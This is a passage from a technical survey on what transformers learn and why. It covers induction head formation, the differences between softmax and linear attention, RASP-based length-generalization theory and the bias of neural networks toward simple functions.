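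In a single attention layer, the output at the last position is a ratio of two sums with one term per token. The terms for Alice's bits don't depend on Bob's markers, so Alice can add up her terms and send only the totals. Bob can then add his own terms and compute the answer. For a network with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, the totals take about $hmp$ bits. If the network solved the task, the players could win with a message of that length, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. A two-layer network needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the length.

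This proof explains why one-layer networks lack induction heads, but it doesn't explain why training would find them in two-layer networks, which can also express many other algorithms.

### Mixing the previous token into the keys

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. During a short window early in training, this difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) in models with more than one layer. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

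The two changes may happen together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest that this may be when a network first learns to combine layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Comparing ordinary one-layer and two-layer models can't settle the question, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine.

They therefore changed the architecture so that each key mixes in the key of the previous token:

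$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is one extra trainable number per head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, then in the sequence 7, 4, 9, 7 the key at position 2 is nearly the key of the 7 before it, while the value there is still 4. This lets a single head do what previously took two heads.

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with these "smeared" keys should show the sudden improvement, and deeper models might show it earlier. Olsson and colleagues saw both effects in the one-layer and two-layer networks they trained. The one-layer result is stronger evidence than the correlation because it rules out the rival explanation that the improvement comes from learning to combine layers, which a one-layer network can't do. It also comes from an experiment that deliberately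 changed one component and used otherwise identical models as controls.

The two-layer result matters more for the preference claim because two-layer networks can express an induction head with or without smeared keys. Smeared keys only made the head easier to implement, and the head formed sooner, so ease of implementation seems to affect when a mechanism forms. The experiment doesn't show that ease determines which of two algorithms a network learns when both fit the data equally well.

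In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) mix each position's keys and values with those of the previous position, using four extra numbers per head. On random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, a one-layer network with this change learned induction much faster than an ordinary two-layer network with twice as many parameters. Making the ordinary network four layers deep did not speed it up. The modified attention had no advantage in a control task that required memorising which token follows each of about 200 fixed pairs, so it doesn't simply make all learning faster.

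Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for large models. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For their full-scale models, they had no results from removing heads and only about 15 snapshots of each model during training. They also had no smeared-key models with more than two layers. They note that large networks have many more heads, so other mechanisms that combine heads across layers could form in the same period of training as induction heads and account for much of the improvement.

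A previous-token head is not the only way to build an induction head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. In the example above, an earlier head would attend from the last 7 to the first 7 and copy its position, which is 1. The induction head would then shift this position forward by one and attend to position 2. This requires the residual stream to contain position information, as it does in GPT-2 but not in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained. The way an architecture encodes position thus affects which circuits are available, so a forecast that a model will learn an induction head could be right about the behaviour and wrong about the circuit.

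### How training assembles the parts

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads appear so suddenly, using two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each prompt contained two labelled images and a third image from one of the same two classes. The labels were random in every prompt, so the network had to match the third image to an earlier one and copy its label. The networks first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt and stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time, then quickly rose to 99.99%.

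To find out which parts of the circuit held up the others, Singh and colleagues *clamped* internal activations. From the start of training, they fixed some activations at the values that a finished circuit would produce and let the network learn the rest. This is a causal test of how a circuit forms, whereas most earlier studies only inspected snapshots from normal training. It revealed three interacting subcircuits:

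- attending to the previous token and copying it forward,
- matching the query to the right key,
- copying the label to the output.

When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token part, the sudden change still occurred but took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly from the start when they supplied everything except the copying part, and almost as smoothly when they supplied everything except the matching part.

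A toy model explains the plateau. In its simplest form, three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the three parts, and the loss is $\frac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at a rate proportional to

$$(1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1 and the third number is still 0.1, it is 0.9. Improving one part hardly reduces the loss until the other parts work. Measures such as weight norm or the number of units describe only the finished circuit, so they don't capture this source of delay.

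The data determined which part was learned most slowly. Adding image classes delayed only matching, while adding labels delayed only copying. Any one of the eight heads in the second layer could also learn the task alone, so the architecture doesn't determine which of several competing induction circuits will contribute most to the output.

Edelman and colleagues examined what a network does while it waits. Their sequences come from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. Each sequence has its own random chain, so the network must estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Edelman and colleagues compare three strategies for this task. Take a short sequence made of three different tokens:

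$$1\;1\;2\;0\;1\;1\;2\;1\;1\;2$$

A uniform guess gives each token a probability of one third. Counting single tokens, or *unigrams*, gives 1 a probability of 60%, because six of the ten tokens are 1s. The better strategy is to count pairs, or *bigrams*. The current token is 2, and the earlier 2s were followed once by 0 and once by 1. Correcting for the small number of observations gives probabilities of 40% for 0, 40% for 1 and 20% for 2. An induction head can do this calculation by attending to every token that followed a 2.

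Two-layer transformers went through these three strategies in order, with a long plateau at unigrams. A one-layer transformer never reached the final stage. Unigrams are easy for softmax attention because a head whose key-query products are all zero attends equally to every token. Ease therefore predicted the order in which the network learned the strategies, but the network ended training on bigrams because they predict better and so give a lower loss.

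The unigram stage delayed the formation of induction heads. Edelman and colleagues trained a network only on chains in which all tokens are equally common in the long run, so unigram counts are useless. The network skipped the plateau, formed an induction head and also did well on ordinary chains. When they added sequences for which unigrams are optimal, the induction head formed later, even though the number of sequences useful for learning it was the same.

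Edelman and colleagues also worked out the first training steps by hand for a simplified network without a softmax. At the first step, the gradient pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens, while the first layer's position weights mostly favour the current token. The weight on the previous token becomes the largest only at the second step, when matching has begun. The calculation also predicted that, as a side effect, the first layer should temporarily give extra weight to tokens any odd number of positions back, although only the token one position back is useful. The researchers then found the same pattern in the full transformer, which confirmed a prediction based on the architecture, the data and the starting weights together.

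The number of heads also matters. When the next token depended on the last two tokens instead of one, a two-layer network with one head per layer did no better than bigrams. With two heads in the first layer, one looked back one token and the other looked back two, and the loss fell much further. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent induction heads for Markov chains of any order, so the single-head failure does not reflect a general limit on two-layer transformers. The networks of Edelman and colleagues had no MLPs, which may have restricted what a single head could do.

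### Softmax and linear attention

The previous-token head is also where softmax and linear attention differ most clearly. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network on separate input and label tokens, so its first layer had to copy each label next to its input. They prove that either kind of attention can do this copying if every token carries a marker for its position. But training failed with linear attention alone, and the network needed a softmax in its first layer. With the softmax, that layer became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the loss dropped.

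Softmax attention learned to copy and linear attention did not, even though linear attention can copy with smaller weights. Suppose the position markers are vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With linear attention, a key-query product of 1 at the right position and 0 everywhere else copies that position exactly. With softmax, the same products would spread attention over the whole sequence. To place 99% of the attention on one of 100 positions, softmax needs a product of about 9.2 at that position.

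In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) offer a better way to compare the two. They studied a single attention layer whose only task is to output the previous token at each position. For a given number of training sequences, they calculated the most probable attention pattern, based on how well each pattern fits the data and how many weight settings produce it. This is close to measuring a share of weight space.

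At the start, when the key-query products are zero, softmax attention averages over all tokens, while linear attention outputs nothing. In the calculations, softmax attention stays near the uniform average until there are about 300 training sequences, then jumps to the copying pattern. Linear attention first learns the uniform average, then shifts gradually towards copying. Standard training with the Adam optimiser confirmed this difference. With 800 sequences, both had learned to copy.

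Linear attention can therefore learn to copy when it is trained directly on copying. In the regression task of von Oswald and colleagues, copying reduces the loss only if the second layer uses the result, so the training signal is much less direct. This may explain their failure, but nobody has tested this explanation on their task. The simplified network of Edelman and colleagues also learned an induction head without a softmax. But its first layer has a separate trainable weight for each distance, so it doesn't have to use queries and keys to favor the previous position.

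A similar difference shows up in language models. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) compares models of about 340 million parameters trained with softmax attention and with four modern variants of linear attention. Induction heads make the kind of prediction needed for tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the same text. On these tokens, the linear variants had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention. On all other tokens, the difference was at most 0.04 nats.

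The gap was widest where an exact match helps most. When a rare token reappeared at least 512 tokens after its first mention, the linear variants' loss on it was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher if the same token preceded both mentions, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher if a different token preceded the second.

A lack of memory doesn't explain this. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single linear layer directly on recall, with as much memory as one layer of their language models, and it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. A linear language model that had not reliably learned to copy by training on ordinary text could copy long passages after fine-tuning on copying. When Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences in the training text and gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant context, the loss on distant rare pairs fell to the level of the standard softmax model.

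These results support the idea that the two kinds of attention have different defaults: softmax attention learns to copy from ordinary text, while linear attention needs data that reward copying more strongly. But Lindqvist and Orvieto studied behaviour and did not identify the circuits behind it. Their linear variants also erase or fade old information, so the lack of softmax may not be the only cause of the difference.

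### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the number of training updates after which induction heads begin to form:

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

$B$ is the batch size, the number of text chunks per update, and $C$ is the context size, the number of tokens in each chunk. With 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 chunks of the same length, it gives about 1,300 updates, or 170 million tokens. With larger batches, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens.

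Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the formula's predicted times and the observed times was 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. Researchers could therefore use the formula to predict the time for a new model of this type before training it. However, the formula contains nothing about the architecture. Aoyama and colleagues obtained its constants by fitting curves to networks that had already formed induction heads, all of them softmax transformers with at least two layers.

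The formula also doesn't predict *whether* induction heads will form. For 16 chunks of 16 tokens, it gives a formation point of about 9 million tokens, but in the experiments no induction heads formed with contexts that short, even after a billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues attribute this to the lack of repeated pairs in short stretches of text.

To test the role of repetition, they trained 60 networks with the same two-layer architecture on artificial text. They varied how often a token reappeared after an earlier pair (the frequency, $P_A$) and how often the same token then followed it again (the reliability, $P_B$). Induction heads formed roughly when

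$$P_B > 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

If 10% of tokens are such reappearances, the same continuation has to follow at least 37% of the time. If only 1% are, it has to follow about 89% of the time. So whether the same architecture learned the mechanism depended on two statistics of the data.

Even where the timing is right, the formula predicts a behaviour rather than a circuit. Aoyama and colleagues detect induction heads by measuring how strongly a head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. A circuit with a previous-token head produces this attention pattern, but so does the position-copying circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2. Aoyama and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's architecture, so the heads they detected could belong to either circuit.

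## Can a programming language modelled on transformers predict what they learn?

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers tend to learn algorithms that can be written as short programs in a language whose every line is easy for a transformer to carry out. Unlike the formula for induction heads, this method needs no data from trained networks to make a prediction, only the length of the program. They tested it through length generalization, because a correct algorithm and a shortcut that fits only the training lengths give different answers on longer inputs.

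### A language without loops

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced the original language, RASP. A RASP program turns one sequence into another of the same length, using two kinds of operation. An *elementwise* operation changes each position separately, for example by multiplying every number by 3. A *select-aggregate* operation moves information between positions. For each position, it selects the positions that pass a yes-or-no test, such as "holds the same token as this one", and outputs the average of their values. If it selects the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30, the output is 15.

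RASP's elementwise operations roughly correspond to a transformer's MLPs, and its select-aggregate operations to attention heads. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step once for every token of a long input.

An algorithm that can be written in RASP may still be hard to learn, because RASP permits arbitrarily complicated elementwise functions and any arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L (the L stands for "learnable"). Ordinary values must be small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it may not add positions together or halve them. A network might learn position encodings that let it find the middle of a 20-token input, but those encodings may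 not work for 50 tokens. RASP-L also adds one option, letting a position receive the largest or smallest selected value instead of the average.

### A program for counting

Suppose the prompt is a start marker, the numbers 2 and 5, and the sign ">". The network must continue with 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. To choose each next token, the program of Zhou and colleagues does the following:

1. Find the most recent start marker and read the two numbers after it, $a$ and $b$.
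2. Read the latest token, $x$.
3. If $x$ is ">", output $a$. If $x$ equals $b$, output the end marker. Otherwise output $x+1$.

RASP-L has no branching either, so the program computes all three possible outputs and masks the two that don't apply. The program doesn't need its own loop because a language model generates one token at a time and adds each to its input, so the program runs once per token.

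None of these steps depends on how many numbers the network has already written. The network finds the start marker the same way whether the marker is ten tokens back or a hundred, so weights that run the program on short sequences also run it on long ones.

Networks trained on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150, and two features of the training helped. Each number from 0 to 154 was a single token, and short training sequences could start anywhere in that range, so a network could learn every step from $x$ to $x+1$ without seeing a long sequence. Zhou and colleagues also packed several examples into each input and shifted them at random, which trained the encodings of all positions.

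### The conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained to near-optimal performance on a task is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- *Realizability:* a single transformer can produce the correct next token for inputs of every length.
- *Simplicity:* there is a simple way to do this, which means that one can write it in RASP-L.
- *Diversity:* no shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

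The counting task shows why diverse training data matters. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks did not generalize at all, presumably because they could learn when to stop without checking for $b$.

The conjecture is based on a stronger "toy model", in which transformers tend to learn the *shortest* RASP-L program that fits the training set. This is a version of the forecast claim with program length as the score. Unlike the conjecture, it also predicts that when the data are not diverse enough, the network will tend to learn whichever shortcut has the shortest program.

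### Seven tasks

Zhou and colleagues found short programs for four tasks and none for three others. They then trained transformers on each task, usually 20 per setting.

| Task | RASP-L method | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from $a$ to $b$ | The program above | Trained up to 60, nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Find the most frequent token | Count earlier matches for each token and take the highest count | Trained up to 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
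| Copy a string without repeats | Induction head | Trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Output the smallest token larger than the current one | Trained up to 35, strong at 50 |
| Copy a string of two symbols | None found | Failed |
| Add two numbers | None found | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

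The two copying tasks differ only in whether tokens can repeat. If they can't, an induction head is enough to copy the string. If they can, as in a string of a's and b's, every token has many earlier matches, so the network has to keep track of its exact place in the original, which requires the position arithmetic that RASP-L forbids.

All seven results agree with the conjecture, but some were weak tests of it, because other researchers had already reported that transformers fail to generalize on parity and addition, and Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to contain what transformers learn easily. A better test is to change a task so that its RASP-L program becomes shorter or longer, then see whether generalization changes too.

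### Rewriting parity and addition

A transformer can't update a running parity bit by bit in one pass, but it can if it writes the running answer into its output, which researchers call a *scratchpad*. Zhou and colleagues also put a letter before each bit, so that the network could find its place without arithmetic on positions. The string 00110 becomes

$$a\,0\;b\,0\;c\,1\;d\,1\;e\,0\;>\;+\;c\;-\;d\;+$$

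The output lists the letter that marks each 1, along with a sign that shows whether the running count of 1s is even (+) or odd (−). The last sign is the answer. Each new token now depends only on the latest sign or the position of the next 1. All the networks trained on strings of up to 40 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit strings.

With another scratchpad, the network first wrote the number of 1s modulo 10. This output was much shorter, but it still required summing over the whole string. Networks learned it more slowly and showed no significant length generalization. In finding the most frequent token, a scratchpad made performance worse, as Zhou and colleagues expected because it required a longer program. A general benefit from writing out intermediate steps therefore can't explain these results.

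The experiments with addition separate the effects of program length and data. The leading digit of a sum is normally written first, but it may depend on a carry from the far right. If the answer is written in reverse, each carry can be worked out from the previous column. That column produces a carry if its two digits add up to more than 9, or if they add up to exactly 9 and the answer has a 0 there, which means that a carry came in. With letters to mark the columns, RASP-L programs exist for both orders, but the program for the normal order is much longer because it has to search for the start of each chain of carries.

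When Zhou and colleagues tested networks on random sums, in which chains of carries are usually short, the networks generalized in both orders. The researchers then tested sums with the longest possible chains, such as 381 + 619. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits were perfect at 50 digits in reverse order, but none generalized in normal order. Networks did generalize in normal order when the training data contained carry chains of all lengths in equal proportion. The networks could therefore learn the longer program, but they needed training data that ruled out shortcuts.

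These experiments come much closer to a forecast than the original seven tasks did, because the researchers used the theory to choose the changes. But the theory predicted only the direction of each effect. Zhou and colleagues say they cannot predict how far a network will generalize or what kind of diversity a task requires.

### Program length against polynomial degree

A measure of simplicity made for transformers should sometimes predict what they learn better than one that ignores the architecture. Abbe and other researchers proposed in 2023 that transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data. Zhou and colleagues found a case where this rule predicts the wrong function.

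The input has 20 bits, and the correct answer is 1 only if all of them are 1. Half of the training inputs consist entirely of 1s, and the others have a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The last five bits are always 1 in training, so the data don't show whether they matter. On these inputs, a polynomial of degree one gives the right answer every time:

$$x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{15}-14$$

The polynomial ignores the last five bits. In the test, the only 0 is among those bits, so the polynomial always answers 1 and is wrong on every input that contains a 0. The shortest RASP-L program is one line that searches for a 0 anywhere in the input. Ignoring the last five bits would require an extra condition. A transformer that learned the shortest program would therefore answer correctly, and the trained transformer scored 100%.

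Zhou and colleagues report that the result does not hold for MLPs, which supports the idea that the architecture matters here. But this is one deliberately chosen case, and they note that neither rule is meant to apply everywhere.

### Does the network run the program?

Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture phenomenological, meaning that it concerns behaviour. They don't claim that the trained weights resemble those of a compiled program, and they leave inspecting the weights to future work.

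They did test the counting networks on unusual inputs, inserting random numbers after a normal prompt where the network's own count should have been. A network running the program should still add 1 to whatever number came last and stop only after $b$. The networks almost always added 1, but those trained on short sequences stopped less reliably and sometimes too early, which probably explains their errors on longer sequences. So these networks had learned most but not all of the program's steps. This is still evidence from behaviour, though it is more specific than accuracy on normal inputs.

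*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) introduces a method that rewrites a trained transformer as an equivalent program, with variables that stand for tokens and positions, and then looks for a shorter program that behaves the same way. For small GPT-2-style networks trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages, the resulting program was often short and readable. This is direct evidence that networks that generalize to longer inputs *can* contain simple RASP-like algorithms. Confirming the toy model would also require showing that no shorter program fits the training data.

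That is hard to do because a short program may exist that nobody has found, and the original conjecture has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that program length is also only a rough measure of difficulty, since a single transformer layer can sometimes carry out several lines.

RASP-L also leaves out details of the architecture that affect learning. Networks with rotary position encodings, a common alternative to the learned encodings in the main experiments, generalized less well across the tasks, even though the programs were the same. Zhou and colleagues note that programs that use only averages compile into linear attention by nearly the same construction as into softmax attention. A one-line program of this kind copies the previous token, so program length cannot explain why softmax attention learns to copy from ordinary text more readily than linear attention. The language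 is also poorly suited to numerical methods such as gradient descent, so it is not useful for predicting in-context regression.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, question whether having a short program makes an algorithm easy to learn. They think a small transformer could plausibly find a short program by chance. But they expect a large transformer with random starting weights to mix many computations together, at least until training finds one worth strengthening. They did not test this expectation.

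Their own measure, the *globality degree*, is the smallest number of input tokens one must read to do measurably better than guessing, if one already knows how often each token occurs. They conjecture that transformers can efficiently begin to learn a task only if this number stays constant as inputs grow. For the parity of a fixed subset of $k$ bits, where $k$ is at most half the input length, the number is $k$. A scratchpad that records the running parity reduces it to 2. Both theories predict that such a scratchpad will help, so its success doesn't favour either.

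They differ on the parity of the whole string, which has no short RASP-L program. Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformer could learn it by averaging all the bits and memorizing an answer for each of the $n+1$ possible averages. This would not contradict a conjecture about length generalization, because a table memorized for strings of $n$ bits would not give the right answers for longer strings.

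### C-RASP

Proving that no program exists for a task requires a precisely defined language. C-RASP, or counting RASP, is such a language, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as the standard formalism for studying the abilities of softmax transformers that generate text. A C-RASP program can combine information across positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy some condition. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and use the result as the condition for another count.

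The two parentheses rules from the experiments of Li and colleagues are examples. EQUAL-COUNT requires one comparison, between the number of opening and closing parentheses. For NESTED, the program also marks every position where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones so far, counts the marks and requires the total to be zero. The program has depth two because the second count depends on the first. Without position information, depth one is not enough to distinguish "())(()" from "(())()", which contain the same numbers of each symbol and end in the same symbol, though only the second is properly nested. Program depth corresponds to the number of layers, so this fits the finding that no one-layer network learned NESTED.

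*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses C-RASP to formalize the conjecture and proves it for an idealized learner. For each $n$, the learner considers the transformers that are correct on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens and picks one that nearly minimizes a penalty on the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and attention that depends only on position. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then once $n$ is large enough, every transformer the learner picks is also correct on inputs of up to $n$ tokens. The program may use position in limited ways, such as looking a fixed distance back or distinguishing odd from even positions.

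The proof first shows that the penalty leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong candidate fails at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough that every wrong candidate fails on at least one of them, only correct candidates remain.

Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks lie outside the framework. Their proof uses a two-player game like the one for one-layer transformers and induction heads, but it covers any fixed number of layers. Alice holds the first half of a sequence of $2N$ tokens and Bob holds the second. Bob needs only about $\log N$ bits from Alice to compute the transformer's outputs on the second half. To copy an arbitrary string, he would need the whole string, so no transformer covered by the theorem can do it. A similar argument covers addition. The argument fails for parity, because Alice needs to send only one bit, but they proved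 separately that parity has no C-RASP program.

The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. For 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize), they found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. As predicted, the transformers generalized to the longer inputs only for the 13 languages that have programs. The results for eight algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions. However, the researchers searched for training settings that worked on lengths up to 100, so they did not choose the networks on training lengths alone.

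Some of these predictions are not obvious. One of the four languages without a C-RASP program consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is a b. A machine with two states can recognize it by remembering the latest a or b, but C-RASP cannot find the most recent symbol when it could be any distance back. Standard measures of a language's complexity were much worse at predicting which languages transformers would generalize on. As *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out, transformers can in principle express all of these tasks, so expressibility at a fixed length doesn't explain the differences.

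The framework's predictions also depend on the architecture. A C-RASP program can easily check whether a string of a's has even length if it can distinguish odd from even positions, but it cannot do so otherwise. Networks without position encodings generalized on the tasks that a program without position information can solve.

The C-RASP theorem predicts whether a network will generalize but not which algorithm it will use, because it treats two programs that accept the same strings as the same solution.

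### How much data is enough?

Huang and colleagues did not say how long the training inputs must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that, for C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from a limit on the program's size alone, even for programs of depth two.

Their proof uses the fact that counting can check multiplication. A C-RASP program can recognize strings of the form

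$$x^n\,(z^n\,y\,\underline{z}^n\,\underline{y})^m$$

where the underlined letters are separate symbols. Such a string contains $n$ copies of $x$, $m$ of $y$ and $nm$ of $z$. By joining pieces like this, one can write a program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve a given polynomial equation in whole numbers. If a safe length could be computed, one could test all strings up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians proved long ago that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

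This is a worst-case result, so simple tasks may not require enormous training inputs. But in general, the existence of a C-RASP program for a task doesn't guarantee that training on inputs up to any particular length will be enough. Yang and colleagues suggest that the result may help explain why generalization in experiments is always partial. Networks trained on inputs of 50 tokens may succeed at 150, but they fail once inputs are long enough.

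A safe length can be computed for a smaller language, C-RASP$_+$. Programs in this language cannot subtract counts, so they can check whether a count has reached a fixed threshold but not whether there are more a's than b's. Yang and colleagues proved that the language matches transformers that round all numbers to a fixed precision, including inside attention. The safe length is exponential in the size of the program. For example, a program that accepts only strings of exactly one million a's needs about 20 bits to store that number, but a learner has to see a string of a million tokens to distinguish it from a program that accepts nothing. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that full C-RASP is too broad for bounds of this kind, and leaves open whether there is a useful language between C-RASP$_+$ and C-RASP.

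The number of training examples matters as well as their length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proved that for C-RASP$_+$, and for C-RASP programs of depth one, a number of examples exponential in the size of the program is enough. The previous bound was doubly exponential. The proof shows that the strings needed to distinguish two programs may be very long but are repetitive, so they have short descriptions like "a thousand a's, then b". There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so fewer examples are needed.

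Zetzsche and colleagues use this bound to explain an apparent counterexample. Parity has no C-RASP program, but parity restricted to strings with at most 50 a's has one, which checks whether the number of a's is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. The theory therefore predicts length generalization on the restricted task, but in experiments transformers fail on it too. The reason may be the program's size, since it lists 26 separate cases. Transformers generalize almost perfectly on the threshold task of checking for more than 50 a's, whose program only has to store one number, which takes six bits. If the bound were simply 2 to the power of these sizes, it would be about 67 million examples for restricted parity and 64 for the threshold task.

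However, the bound gives a number of examples that is enough, and fewer might suffice, as Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge. The failure on restricted parity therefore fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The failure does show that the existence of a C-RASP program is too weak a criterion, and their refinement restores the original conjecture's condition that the program be short.

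## Where does the preference for simple solutions come from?

Whether a short program can solve a task predicts fairly well whether transformers will generalize on it. But training only adjusts weights to reduce a loss and has no access to programs, so something else must make simple algorithms more likely. There are two main explanations. The first is that simple functions may already be more common in the untrained network. If far more weight settings compute simple functions than complex ones, almost any search will end at a simple one. The second is that training may reach simple solutions before complex ones and stop at the first that fits the data.

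The difference matters for forecasting because researchers can measure a preference in the untrained network, whereas the path of training also depends on the data, the starting weights and the optimiser.

### Why random weights produce simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

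A case small enough to work out by hand shows why. Take a single unit with two inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, that answers "yes" if

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$$

and "no" otherwise, and draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ from the same Gaussian distribution. If $|b|$ exceeds $|w_1|+|w_2|$, the inputs cannot change the answer, so the function is constant. If $|w_1|$ exceeds $|w_2|+|b|$, the answer depends on $x_1$ alone. If none of the three outweighs the other two together, the unit computes a function like AND or OR, which uses both inputs.

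The two constant functions and the four functions that depend on one input each have a share of about 10.8%. The eight functions like AND or OR each have only 4.4%, because they require all three numbers to be roughly balanced.

In larger networks the differences are enormous. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. It can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions. If they all had equal shares, even ten billion samples would almost never include the same function twice. Instead, the $r$-th most common function had a share of roughly

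$$\frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r}$$

By this formula, about 1% of random networks compute the most common function, and the share computing each function varies across 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

The common functions were also the simple ones, as measured by how well a compression program could shorten their lists of outputs. A counting argument explains this. Suppose a function has a share of one in a million. At most a million functions can be that common, so a number of 20 bits is enough to pick it out, given a description of the network. Common functions therefore have short descriptions. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version of this bound,

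$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where $P(f)$ is the function's share, $\tilde K(f)$ is its estimated complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function.

The argument shows that common functions must be simple, but many simple functions could still be rare, and it doesn't prove that any function is common. The bound is also nearly the same for every architecture, so experiments are needed to find out which simple functions a particular architecture favours.

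### Does training follow these shares?

One way to predict which functions training will find is to draw networks with random weights and keep only those that fit the training data. The functions that appear most often among the remaining networks are the predicted outcomes. This would take far too long, so in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated the result with Gaussian processes, which describe random networks of infinite width. To compare this estimate with training, they trained a real network up to a million times from different starting weights and counted how often it found each function.

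In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Two trained networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ functions. Training produced one of the same few tens of functions 90% of the time. These functions also dominated the estimate for random networks, and each function's probability under training was typically within a factor of ten of its estimated probability for random networks. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional and recurrent networks, and the choice of optimiser had only small effects. They conclude that most of the preference exists before training starts.

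A correlation doesn't show whether the shares cause the outcome, so researchers in the same group later varied the preference itself. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, they used networks with tanh units, because the preference for simple functions in these networks is weaker when the random starting weights are larger. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with large starting weights did much worse on simple targets, but all the networks did badly on very complex ones.

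Even the networks with large starting weights had a strong preference for simplicity in one sense, since their simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as common as the average function. But the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of complexity, so random networks are spread evenly over the levels of complexity only if each function's share halves with every bit. With small starting weights, the spread was almost even. With large ones, the shares fell more slowly, so most random networks computed complex functions.

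The researchers also used the untrained network and the data to predict how complex the learned functions would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the fraction of random networks at that level by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level fit the training data. The product closely matched the complexity of the functions that training found, although this method does not predict which algorithm a network will learn.

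### Activation functions and other components

Changing the size of the starting weights changes both the share of random weight settings that produce each function and the point where training begins. Changing the architecture is a cleaner test. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave many kinds of network random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly its output varied across the grid.

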